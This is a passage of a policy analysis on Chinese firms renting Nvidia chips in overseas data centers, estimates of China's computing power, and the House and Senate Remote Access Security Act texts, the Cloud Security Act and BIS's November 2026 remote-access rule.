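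The four deals in the table add up to about 123,000 chips, and the unconfirmed Oracle contract accounts for four fifths of them.

### Wider reports, and the rush of November 2026

Other reports cover more companies in less detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance had used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. It expects much of the region's new computing power to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under contracts of five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, though some may not have obtained it.

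On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to train its AI models. He called this an attempt to get around export controls. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, links the accusation to the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Whether Moonshot broke any rule would depend on who owned the chips and how they reached Thailand.

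*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. The agency was starting late, since Chinese companies had been signing such contracts for at least a year.

On November 12, Reuters cited three unnamed people who said that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China before Washington tightened its rules (carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity abroad, and some companies had contacted data-center operators about reserving it. Two of the three people said that smaller AI labs were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The story is good evidence that the companies valued rented chips, but it does not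 establish that they signed new contracts.

Supply was tightening at the same time. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. If the quota applies to capacity, Chinese customers could still rent almost half of it. After BIS tightened licensing for five countries later that month, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

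### Lawful rental, front companies and smuggling

Suppose that a Chinese company is using 1,000 Blackwell chips that a Malaysian company bought for a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Before November 2026, the legal position depended on facts that the chips' location does not reveal:

- If the Malaysian company is independent and rents out time on the chips, the rental is generally lawful.
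- If the Malaysian company is a front with a Chinese parent, the chips needed a license to go to Johor, because the license requirement follows the parent's headquarters.
- If the Malaysian company secretly sends the chips on to Shenzhen, it is smuggling them. The Chinese company then has the hardware itself and has no need to rent.

Front companies can rent chips as well as buy them. Caijing says that using a shell company and false documents to deceive a cloud provider can bring US penalties. Hiding the customer matters most if the provider could not lawfully have served that customer openly, for instance because the customer is under Treasury sanctions or works for Chinese military intelligence. Caijing also says that a company on BIS's Entity List breaks the rules if it rents controlled chips without a license, which goes further than BIS's own reasoning in 2009.

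Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site the reporters did not know about. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China.

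Reuters also found in Singapore business filings that an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with links to Megaspeed. A customer may have an ordinary reason to help pay for a data center it wants to use, but the financing would raise a licensing question if it gave Alibaba ownership or control of the chips. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Even if true, it would not show where the chips went.

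US prosecutors have made more detailed allegations about smuggling. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went on to China. No court has convicted the defendants.

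Before the charges, those purchases could have looked like part of the region's data-center boom. Contracted data-center capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures quoted by Caijing. Nvidia's accounts are of little help in tracing the chips, because they record sales by billing location. Singapore accounts for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue by that measure, but Caijing reports that more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

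Customers and providers could answer many of these questions by publishing their contracts, but they have commercial reasons not to. In the Nscale and Datasection deals, the Chinese company rented through a subsidiary or a third party, and both rentals were lawful as reported, so the use of an intermediary is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Estimates of the total

The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converted each type of chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. It then added up four sources of supply:

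| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Remote access makes up about 36 percent of the 2.8 million total. It adds 56 percent to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

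ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate remote access. It gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, then repeatedly drew a random size from each range and added them up. A cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor had the most influence on the result. The simulation also multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals, and no data can determine that factor precisely.

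The four deals in the table at the start of this section cover only a small part of the estimate. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so even if all 123,000 chips were as powerful as B200s, the deals would total about 308,000 H100-equivalents. The Oracle contract with Tencent also became public only after ChinaTalk made its calculation.

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance because Corvino assumed that 20 percent of China's chips are operating at any given moment, and changing that by one percentage point moves his total by roughly 186,000. A total derived from demand also gives little indication of how much of the supply is rented.

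King (2026) set upper and lower limits instead in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main US chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, subtracting the chips that leading US labs use leaves 11 million, and further adjustments bring the figure down to 9 million. To reach that limit, Chinese customers would have to rent every chip on the market. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Since King and ChinaTalk both relied heavily on news reports, they could easily have missed the same contracts.

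The latest figures come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about 1 million from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes South China Morning Post coverage. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of that rented, raising the rented share from 22 percent to 32 percent. It made that forecast before BIS issued the November 2026 rule.

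These estimates agree better on how much China rents than on how much it owns. ChinaTalk puts the number of chips in China at 1.8 million, while the Institute for Progress's total implies 3.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million chips if the world total was 20 million. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since Chinese companies kept acquiring chips during 2026. Researchers also count smuggled chips differently, which is another likely reason.

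### The case that other sources matter more

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips in distant data centers for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but most of the traffic during training passes between chips in the same building. The customer uploads its data beforehand and downloads the model afterward. Data-center staff told Caijing that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, and Tencent's executives have said that new capacity will go first to training. A reader who disagreed with ChinaTalk in the comments thought that China's restrictions on sending user data overseas were a bigger obstacle than the delay.

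ChinaTalk's ranges for Chinese-made chips and rented American chips overlap so much that the Chinese-made chips could easily be the larger source of computing power. China also has plenty of data-center space for these chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity there, more than in the rest of Asia.

But China has trouble making enough advanced chips to fill those buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's flagship AI data center has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

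Licensed sales could overtake rental if Washington approves enough of them. US licenses for Nvidia's H200 reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so fourteen customers buying the maximum would match the rented total. Measuring in H100-equivalents understates the usefulness of the H20s that China has already bought. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their high memory bandwidth makes them good at running trained models. Licensed sales have not included Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can rent.

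Smugglers can supply Blackwell chips too, and the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling is above its central estimate for rental. That range is very sensitive to new evidence. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. But smuggled chips are expensive, and Nvidia does not service them. According to Downing, a rack of B300s sells for as much as $2.8 million on the black market. Renting has probably been easier for a company that needs thousands of working Blackwell chips in one place.

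Computing power from any source explains only part of China's progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It says much of China's ability to stay this close comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

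## What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) is a bill that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license to use a chip over a network. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS has maintained since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. RASA would keep those three terms unchanged and add remote access as a fourth activity the government can control. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. The Senate has a narrower version, S. 3519, and in December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to include some remote-access language in the annual defense bill.

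### The House definition

The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the House text and the floor debate. Under the House definition, remote access takes place only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone gains access to an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".
- That person is a "foreign person".
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, and from somewhere other than the item's physical location.
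- The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
- The secretary of commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Latham & Watkins explains that BIS generally takes the phrase about jurisdiction to mean "subject to the EAR". An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia therefore qualifies, and so do many ordinary products that seldom need an export license.

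The Act already uses the term "foreign person," which applies whether or not the person's country is hostile to the United States. A German carmaker and a Chinese AI lab are both foreign persons. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is not, because it is incorporated in the United States, though an employee who logs in from Hangzhou could be.

The chip can be anywhere, so a customer in Hangzhou has remote access whether the chip is in Virginia or Malaysia. But engineers who fly to Malaysia and work inside the data center do not have remote access, at least if "location" means the building and not the country.

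The words about negligence describe the customer's access, and customers who rent a thousand chips usually do so deliberately. The words would matter more if BIS applied them to a provider that failed to check who was behind an account. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), takes them to require at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely. The House added a sentence so that this wording would not change the state of mind prosecutors must prove in criminal cases, where the Act requires a willful violation. Negligence could therefore lead to civil penalties but not to prison.

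The last condition gives the secretary of commerce most of the control over what the Act covers. Nothing counts as remote access under the Act until the secretary makes a determination, however many chips a customer rents. "Could pose" is a low standard, and the House text does not specify which risks qualify or set a procedure or deadline for the determination.

In the floor debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave three examples of dangerous uses: surveillance that undermines human rights, the training of certain harmful AI models, and access to tools for offensive cyber operations. He also said the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Those examples and the limit to those four countries are in the Senate bill but not in the House bill, which members were about to vote on.

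### Changes to the rest of the Act

The House bill amends ten sections of the Act, counting the section on definitions. The other nine changes mostly insert "remote access" beside the existing terms:

- **Policy (section 4811).** Remote access joins exports in the statement of what Congress wants the government to control.
- **Powers (sections 4812 and 4813).** The president gets a third grant of authority, over remote access by foreign persons. The secretary could require licenses for it, restrict it for listed foreign parties, and notify an individual company that it needs a license.
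- **Administration (sections 4814 to 4816).** BIS could use its existing licensing system for remote access and would help companies comply.
- **Penalties and enforcement (sections 4819 and 4820).** The Act's ban on misleading the government would extend to statements about remote access. BIS could bar a violator from using items remotely or from supplying such use to others.
- **Other laws (section 4825).** Remote access joins exports in the provisions on how the Act relates to other statutes.

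The bill also replaces "export controls" with "controls" in several places. This fits its design, which does not redefine renting as exporting. BIS could require a license without changing the reasoning in its old opinions.

The new authority would also come under section 4812(c), which requires the president to apply controls regardless of the nature of the transaction. So a provider could not avoid a license requirement by offering the chips as a free trial or calling the rental an arrangement between two branches of the same company.

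Before BIS issues a regulation on remote access, the secretary would have to brief the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on the risk, how the regulation addresses it, and the effect on the economy. The committees could not veto the regulation.

### How the Senate text differs

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* on December 17, 2025. The table compares it with the House text.

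| Feature | House, H.R. 2683 | Senate, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Customers | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern", tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Customer's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
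| Customer's state of mind | At least negligent | Not specified |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Examples of risk | None | AI training, offensive cyber tools, surveillance |
| Main grant of power | Covers access by the customer | Covers provision of access by the supplier |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |
| Reporting | Briefings for two committees | Briefings for Congress, plus a public report within a year |

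Limiting the Act to items on the Commerce Control List would exclude most everyday products but not advanced AI chips, which are already on the list under 3A090.

The Senate bill's limit on customers is narrower than the one BIS uses for shipping chips, because it covers only four of the countries in Country Group D:5, along with Hong Kong and Macau. However, it includes any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries, with no exception for companies incorporated in the United States. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary could therefore fall under the Senate bill if its staff in Singapore used the chips, although it is not a "foreign person" under the House bill. Both bills would cover Spring, the Singapore company through which ByteDance reportedly rented chips in Norway.

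The Senate bill also includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of the four governments. That clearly covers a person living in Shanghai. It may also cover a Chinese citizen who has lived in Canada for 20 years, since states claim some jurisdiction over their citizens abroad.

A Chinese engineer who logs in from California to a cluster in Texas could count as having remote access under the House bill. The Senate bill would not cover that engineer, because it requires the customer to be outside the United States. Under the Senate bill, a company could therefore try to avoid the controls by placing a few employees in an American office to run its training jobs.

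The Senate text's phrase "has demonstrated" could be the most important difference in the table. Under the House text, the secretary could act on a forecast. The Senate wording seems to require evidence that the risk has already appeared, which would be harder to produce for a new kind of chip or misuse. But use can demonstrate a *risk* without having caused any harm, so a test showing that a model trained on rented chips could help design a pathogen might be enough.

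The Senate's first example of a serious risk is training an AI model that makes it substantially easier to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, conducts automated cyberattacks against many targets, or evades human control through deception. The last of these is unusual in US export law because it concerns how an AI system behaves and not only who uses it. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the secretary could rely on other risks, though a court might expect them to be comparably serious.

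The House and Senate versions also grant power over different sides of the transaction. The House version would control "remote access" by the foreign person and refers to the provision of access in later amendments, while the Senate version would control the provision of access from the start. The practical difference is small, because both versions extend the penalties to customers and providers.

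### A power, not a license regime

If the House bill became law tomorrow, the Hangzhou company that rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia could go on using them. Several things would have to happen before its provider needed a license:

1. The secretary of commerce determines that use of such chips could pose a serious risk.
2. The secretary briefs the two committees.
3. BIS issues a regulation stating which items, customers and uses need a license, and how it will judge applications.
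4. The regulation takes effect, and the provider applies for a license or ends the contract.

The bill would give BIS wide discretion in the third step, as Latham & Watkins and Freshfields both stress. The agency could cover only large clusters of 3A090 chips rented to Chinese companies, or it could cover many other technologies and countries.

Both bills would add remote access to the list of events that the president "shall control" under section 4812(a) of the Act. Although "shall" suggests a requirement, the definition of remote access applies only after the secretary makes a determination, so an administration could leave cloud rentals alone by not making one.

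Blocking foreign entities' unlicensed remote access to controlled items would take a strict regulation issued under the bill, but some descriptions attribute that effect to the bill itself. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from remote access to controlled items without a license. The advocacy group FDD Action writes in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that as a result of the bill adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology.

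Once BIS had written a regulation, it could bring cases against both US and non-US parties, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. This would be a large change, because the present control on services covers only US persons and a short list of military and weapons-related activities. A Malaysian provider with no American staff would also need a license, because its chips are subject to US jurisdiction. BIS would have trouble auditing that provider, but it could threaten to cut off its supply of chips.

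### From the 2024 bill to the defense package

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, on September 9, 2024. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) covered items on the Commerce Control List and listed examples of risk, as the present Senate bill does. Its examples were training dangerous AI models, using a quantum computer for purposes such as offensive cyber operations, and using hacking tools. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and expired there when that Congress ended.

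Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new, much broader version on April 7, 2025. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* had no test of serious risk and let the secretary extend the definition to "any other form of access" by regulation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0 that month. By the time the full House voted, its sponsors had removed the open-ended clause and added the conditions about risk and state of mind, but they had not restored the list of examples or the limit to the Commerce Control List.

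The House passed the bill 369–22 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against it, so the debate doesn't show why 22 members voted no. The main disagreement was over President Trump. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, supported the bill but blamed the president for rescinding the January 2025 rule on AI chips without replacing it.

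S. 3519 has been with the Senate Banking Committee since its introduction. At the end of July 2026 it was still pending, and the law firm Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, either alone or as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Sponsors like to attach measures to that act because Congress passes one every year.

Lawmakers were already using the defense bill for other chip measures. In July, Chow reported on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October the two chambers were reconciling their defense bills, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip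 measures for the first time, according to Political Wire, citing Politico (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

RASA is not one of the three measures, which are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. However, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act also includes language, backed by Senator McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. The bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures, and Scott's was the last approval they needed.

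McCormick is the lead sponsor of S. 3519, so the new language may well come from that bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the package. If the language follows S. 3519, BIS will gain the power to control remote access but will still have to write the rules. If it prohibits certain rentals directly, it will go further than either version of RASA. If it covers only overseas data centers, as Faisal's description suggests, it will leave out chips in the United States, which both versions include.

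### Which cloud services should count

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service, a term it takes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this scope is too narrow. The table shows the main options for services.

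| Service | What the customer does | Senate bill | IAPS proposal | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Rents computing capacity and installs its own software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform as a service (PaaS) | Runs its own programs on a system that the provider manages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software as a service (SaaS) | Uses the provider's finished program, such as a chatbot | No | No | Yes |

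The Senate bill would let BIS require a license if the Hangzhou company rented bare servers, but not if it switched to a managed training service. With the managed service, the company would upload its data and code, and the provider's system would divide the work among the chips and restart any that failed. The company would still use the same chips for the same purpose and download the same model.

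The criticism seems right, because how much of the software the provider manages has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A limit based on it would also reward providers for adding a layer of management to what is really a chip rental.

IAPS would add platform services to the Senate definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". The word "operate" may be too broad, because many companies run a developer's finished model through a managed platform. That is close to software as a service, which IAPS's recommendation does not otherwise cover.

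IAPS also considered whether to cover only the classifications for AI chips, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR. It recommends keeping the Senate's choice, the Commerce Control List. That would let BIS control remote use of sensitive items besides AI chips, such as chip-design software, without giving it power over ordinary products.

Including software as a service would also give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models. In a case IAPS describes, the secretary of commerce informed the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls for military-intelligence uses and users, and referred to sending or taking a model out of the country. A person who types questions into a chatbot does not receive the model,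 so it was unclear whether the letter covered ordinary use, but Anthropic shut off access to the application anyway.

IAPS thinks Congress could use RASA to settle what BIS may do about access to models, so that the government would not have to stretch poorly suited powers. It warns that Congress would need to set careful limits. The House text has few limits, and its only substantive check on a rule about chatbots would be the secretary's finding that their use could pose a serious risk.

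### Objections and replies

Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of compliance. In Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn of significant disruption, because cloud companies have worked for almost twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. Remote access is also harder to monitor than chip shipments, which each have a buyer, a destination and a customs form. A cloud company may open thousands of accounts in a day, and a customer can change what it runs from one hour to the next.

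Latham & Watkins says companies might have to screen customers, check the location of their IP addresses, control who can log in, and keep records for audits. These checks are feasible, but a determined customer can defeat some of them. For example, a location check would not have identified ByteDance behind a Singapore company. To find such a link, a provider would have to investigate ownership, which is slower and more expensive.

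The law firm's other main concern is that the House text would let BIS regulate remote use of a much wider range of technology than the AI chips lawmakers talk about. For example, a European engineer who runs American design software on a server in Germany could need a license if a future secretary decided that the software posed a risk.

Uncertainty could also drive foreign customers away. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access to the cloud, even if only while BIS considers an application. A hospital or bank outside the United States might prefer a provider that Washington cannot order to disconnect it. This worry is reasonable for customers in any country under the House text, but the Senate text mostly limits it to customers with ties to the four named countries.

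The loss of Chinese customers would be more direct and could include large contracts, such as Oracle's reported $7 billion deal with Tencent. Chinese companies could not avoid a well-enforced rule by switching to a British or Japanese provider that used Nvidia chips, because those chips are subject to US jurisdiction. But they could switch to providers that used Chinese-made chips, so part of the revenue might go to Huawei and its customers. How much would depend on whether Huawei could make enough chips.

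The sponsors argue that renting controlled chips should face the same rules as buying them. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the Congressional Record, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Sen. Dave McCormick, applies this principle to a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center. Commerce could require a license if it found the access to be a security risk.

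The principle is persuasive for AI training, because the customer keeps the trained model afterward, but weaker for uses that stop when the rental ends. It is also a better argument for the Senate's limit to the Commerce Control List than for the House's broad definition.

BIS could already require a license if an American provider knowingly assisted Chinese military intelligence or certain weapons programs, and its November 2026 rule restricts remote access by controlling the hardware. So McCormick goes too far in also saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on advanced chips remotely. How much RASA would add now depends partly on whether the November 2026 rule is lawful.

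Supporters respond to concerns about cost by saying that the bill itself imposes no restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this argument in a February 20 letter to Senate leaders, which representatives of three other organizations also signed. The argument is accurate, but it will not reassure a cloud company signing a five-year contract, because the company has to guess how BIS will use the power the bill gives it.

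As evidence of harm, the letter also cites Tencent's rental of Blackwell chips through Datasection and a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. It also cites a finding by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that nearly three quarters of suppliers in a large sample of the Chinese military's AI contracts were civilian companies with no state ownership. This makes it plausible that commercial AI reaches the Chinese military, but it does not establish that models trained on rented chips have done so.

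Wyden argues that keeping advanced chips away from China and Russia protects America's lead in AI. Cloud companies could agree and still object to losing customers. The Senate bill responds to some of their concerns. It would require BIS's briefings to Congress to cover the effect on American cloud companies, and the public report to recommend ways to reduce compliance costs, protect privacy and speed up licensing. The secretary would also have to hold a public roundtable with industry. The House bill requires only a briefing on the economic effects in general.

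### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department if the customer has links to a US adversary, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

The sponsors say that existing law prevents providers from giving customers' content or records to the government. They appear to mean the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that restricts such disclosures unless an exception applies, such as a warrant. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) describes the legal risks as "extraordinary".

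Suppose an American provider notices that a customer, supposedly a Singapore retailer, is training a model on satellite images of naval bases, and that its bills are paid from China. The provider can close the account, but it may violate the privacy law if it sends the customer's records to BIS. The Cloud Security Act would let the provider send them.

The sponsors have described the bill inconsistently. Moolenaar said it would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identities. IANS describes the reporting as voluntary, and Gottheimer spoke of giving companies the legal clarity to report. The bill could require identity checks and still leave reporting voluntary, but mandatory checks would burden the industry much more than permission to report.

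Voluntary reporting would help BIS most where a rental already breaks a rule, such as when the customer works for Chinese military intelligence. If an ordinary Chinese company rents lawfully exported chips to train a shopping assistant, the provider may have nothing to report. RASA would make the reports more useful because BIS could write rules that make some of those rentals violations.

Providers also have reasons not to use the permission. They could lose a large customer by reporting it, and other foreign customers might worry that their records would be next. Many providers cannot see what their customers run, so they would have little to report beyond names, payments and the number of chips. In three of the four rentals that journalists have described in most detail, the provider was British or Japanese, and a change to American privacy law would probably do little to bring those contracts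 to BIS's attention.

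## How does the November 2026 rule restrict remote access without a new statute?

Under the November 2026 rule, whether a data center's chips need a license can depend on who its customers are. A company that exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if it knows they are for a data center that will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. The Export Control Reform Act has covered exports, reexports and transfers since 2018, so BIS did not wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Lawyers can still dispute whether the Export Control Reform Act supports the whole rule, especially the part about chips that are already in place.

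BIS released the 132-page rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before issuing a final one, but the Act exempts export controls from that requirement. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on this exemption. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because of an executive order on terminology.

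### What needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). As the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, a transaction needs a license if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone exports, reexports or makes an in-country transfer of an advanced computing item.
- The item is for a data center, in any location, that will provide direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power.
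- That computing power is for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The person making the export, reexport or transfer has "knowledge" of these facts.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, and the supplier must have the knowledge at the time of the transaction. The control covers AI chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, some related products that BIS classifies with encryption equipment, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that has its own entry under 3A090.

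The new control depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, and the data center itself could be in Norway or Japan. Some early coverage misdescribed this. Johnson, for example, wrote that the control restricts shipments to data centers in embargoed countries, but those shipments already needed licenses.

BIS's 2023 control on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies already covered a Chinese cloud provider with servers abroad, but not an independent Malaysian provider, even if all its customers were Chinese. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls" because it applies the same headquarters test to both the company that receives the chips and that company's customers.

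The rule also applies when the supplier knows much less than the May 2025 guidance required. That guidance applied only if the supplier knew that a model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the new rule, a dealer about to sell 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian provider needs a license if it has seen the provider's contract to rent them to a company in Hangzhou, even if that company is building a shopping assistant. BIS reasons that this much computing power could train or run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation, whatever the customer's stated purpose.

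The word "indirect" should make it harder to use intermediaries. ByteDance reportedly rented chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary, an arrangement that the ultimate-parent test would cover. Tencent reportedly dealt with its Japanese provider through a third party. If that third party was an independent company, the headquarters test alone would not cover the arrangement, but Tencent would still have indirect access. BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. A supplier that skips those checks could have trouble arguing that it did not know who the customer was.

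Morrison Foerster also explains that companies cannot rely on the EAR's allowance for foreign-made products with few American parts if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A server maker therefore cannot avoid the control by putting a few covered American chips into a large foreign-made system.

### Chips that are already installed

A data center may begin serving Chinese companies long after it buys its chips, so the supplier may have sold the chips lawfully without knowing about the later customers. The rule makes the data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, responsible for getting a license when the use changes. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

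Suppose a Malaysian provider buys 2,000 H100s to serve banks in Kuala Lumpur. A year later it loses a customer and offers half the chips to the Hangzhou company. The chips do not move and the provider still owns them, but under the rule the provider would be making an in-country transfer without a license. Before November 2026, it was debatable whether a new cloud customer counted as a change in a chip's "end-use or end user". BIS now holds that a new customer can count if it is headquartered in a country the rule targets and rents enough computing power.

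The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The opinion still covers a provider that rents 100 chips to a Chinese company, or any number to a German one. But a foreign provider with a large Chinese customer can no longer rely on it much, because the license requirement now applies to the chips the provider holds.

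A data center that was already supplying a significant volume to such customers before the rule's publication must obtain a license within 90 days of the November 19 effective date (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so a provider could miss the deadline because BIS took too long to process its application.

The threat of future restrictions is an unusual penalty. BIS could presumably refuse to let the provider buy more American chips, which would hurt a growing cloud company more than one that already has all the chips it needs and plans to rent them to one customer for five years.

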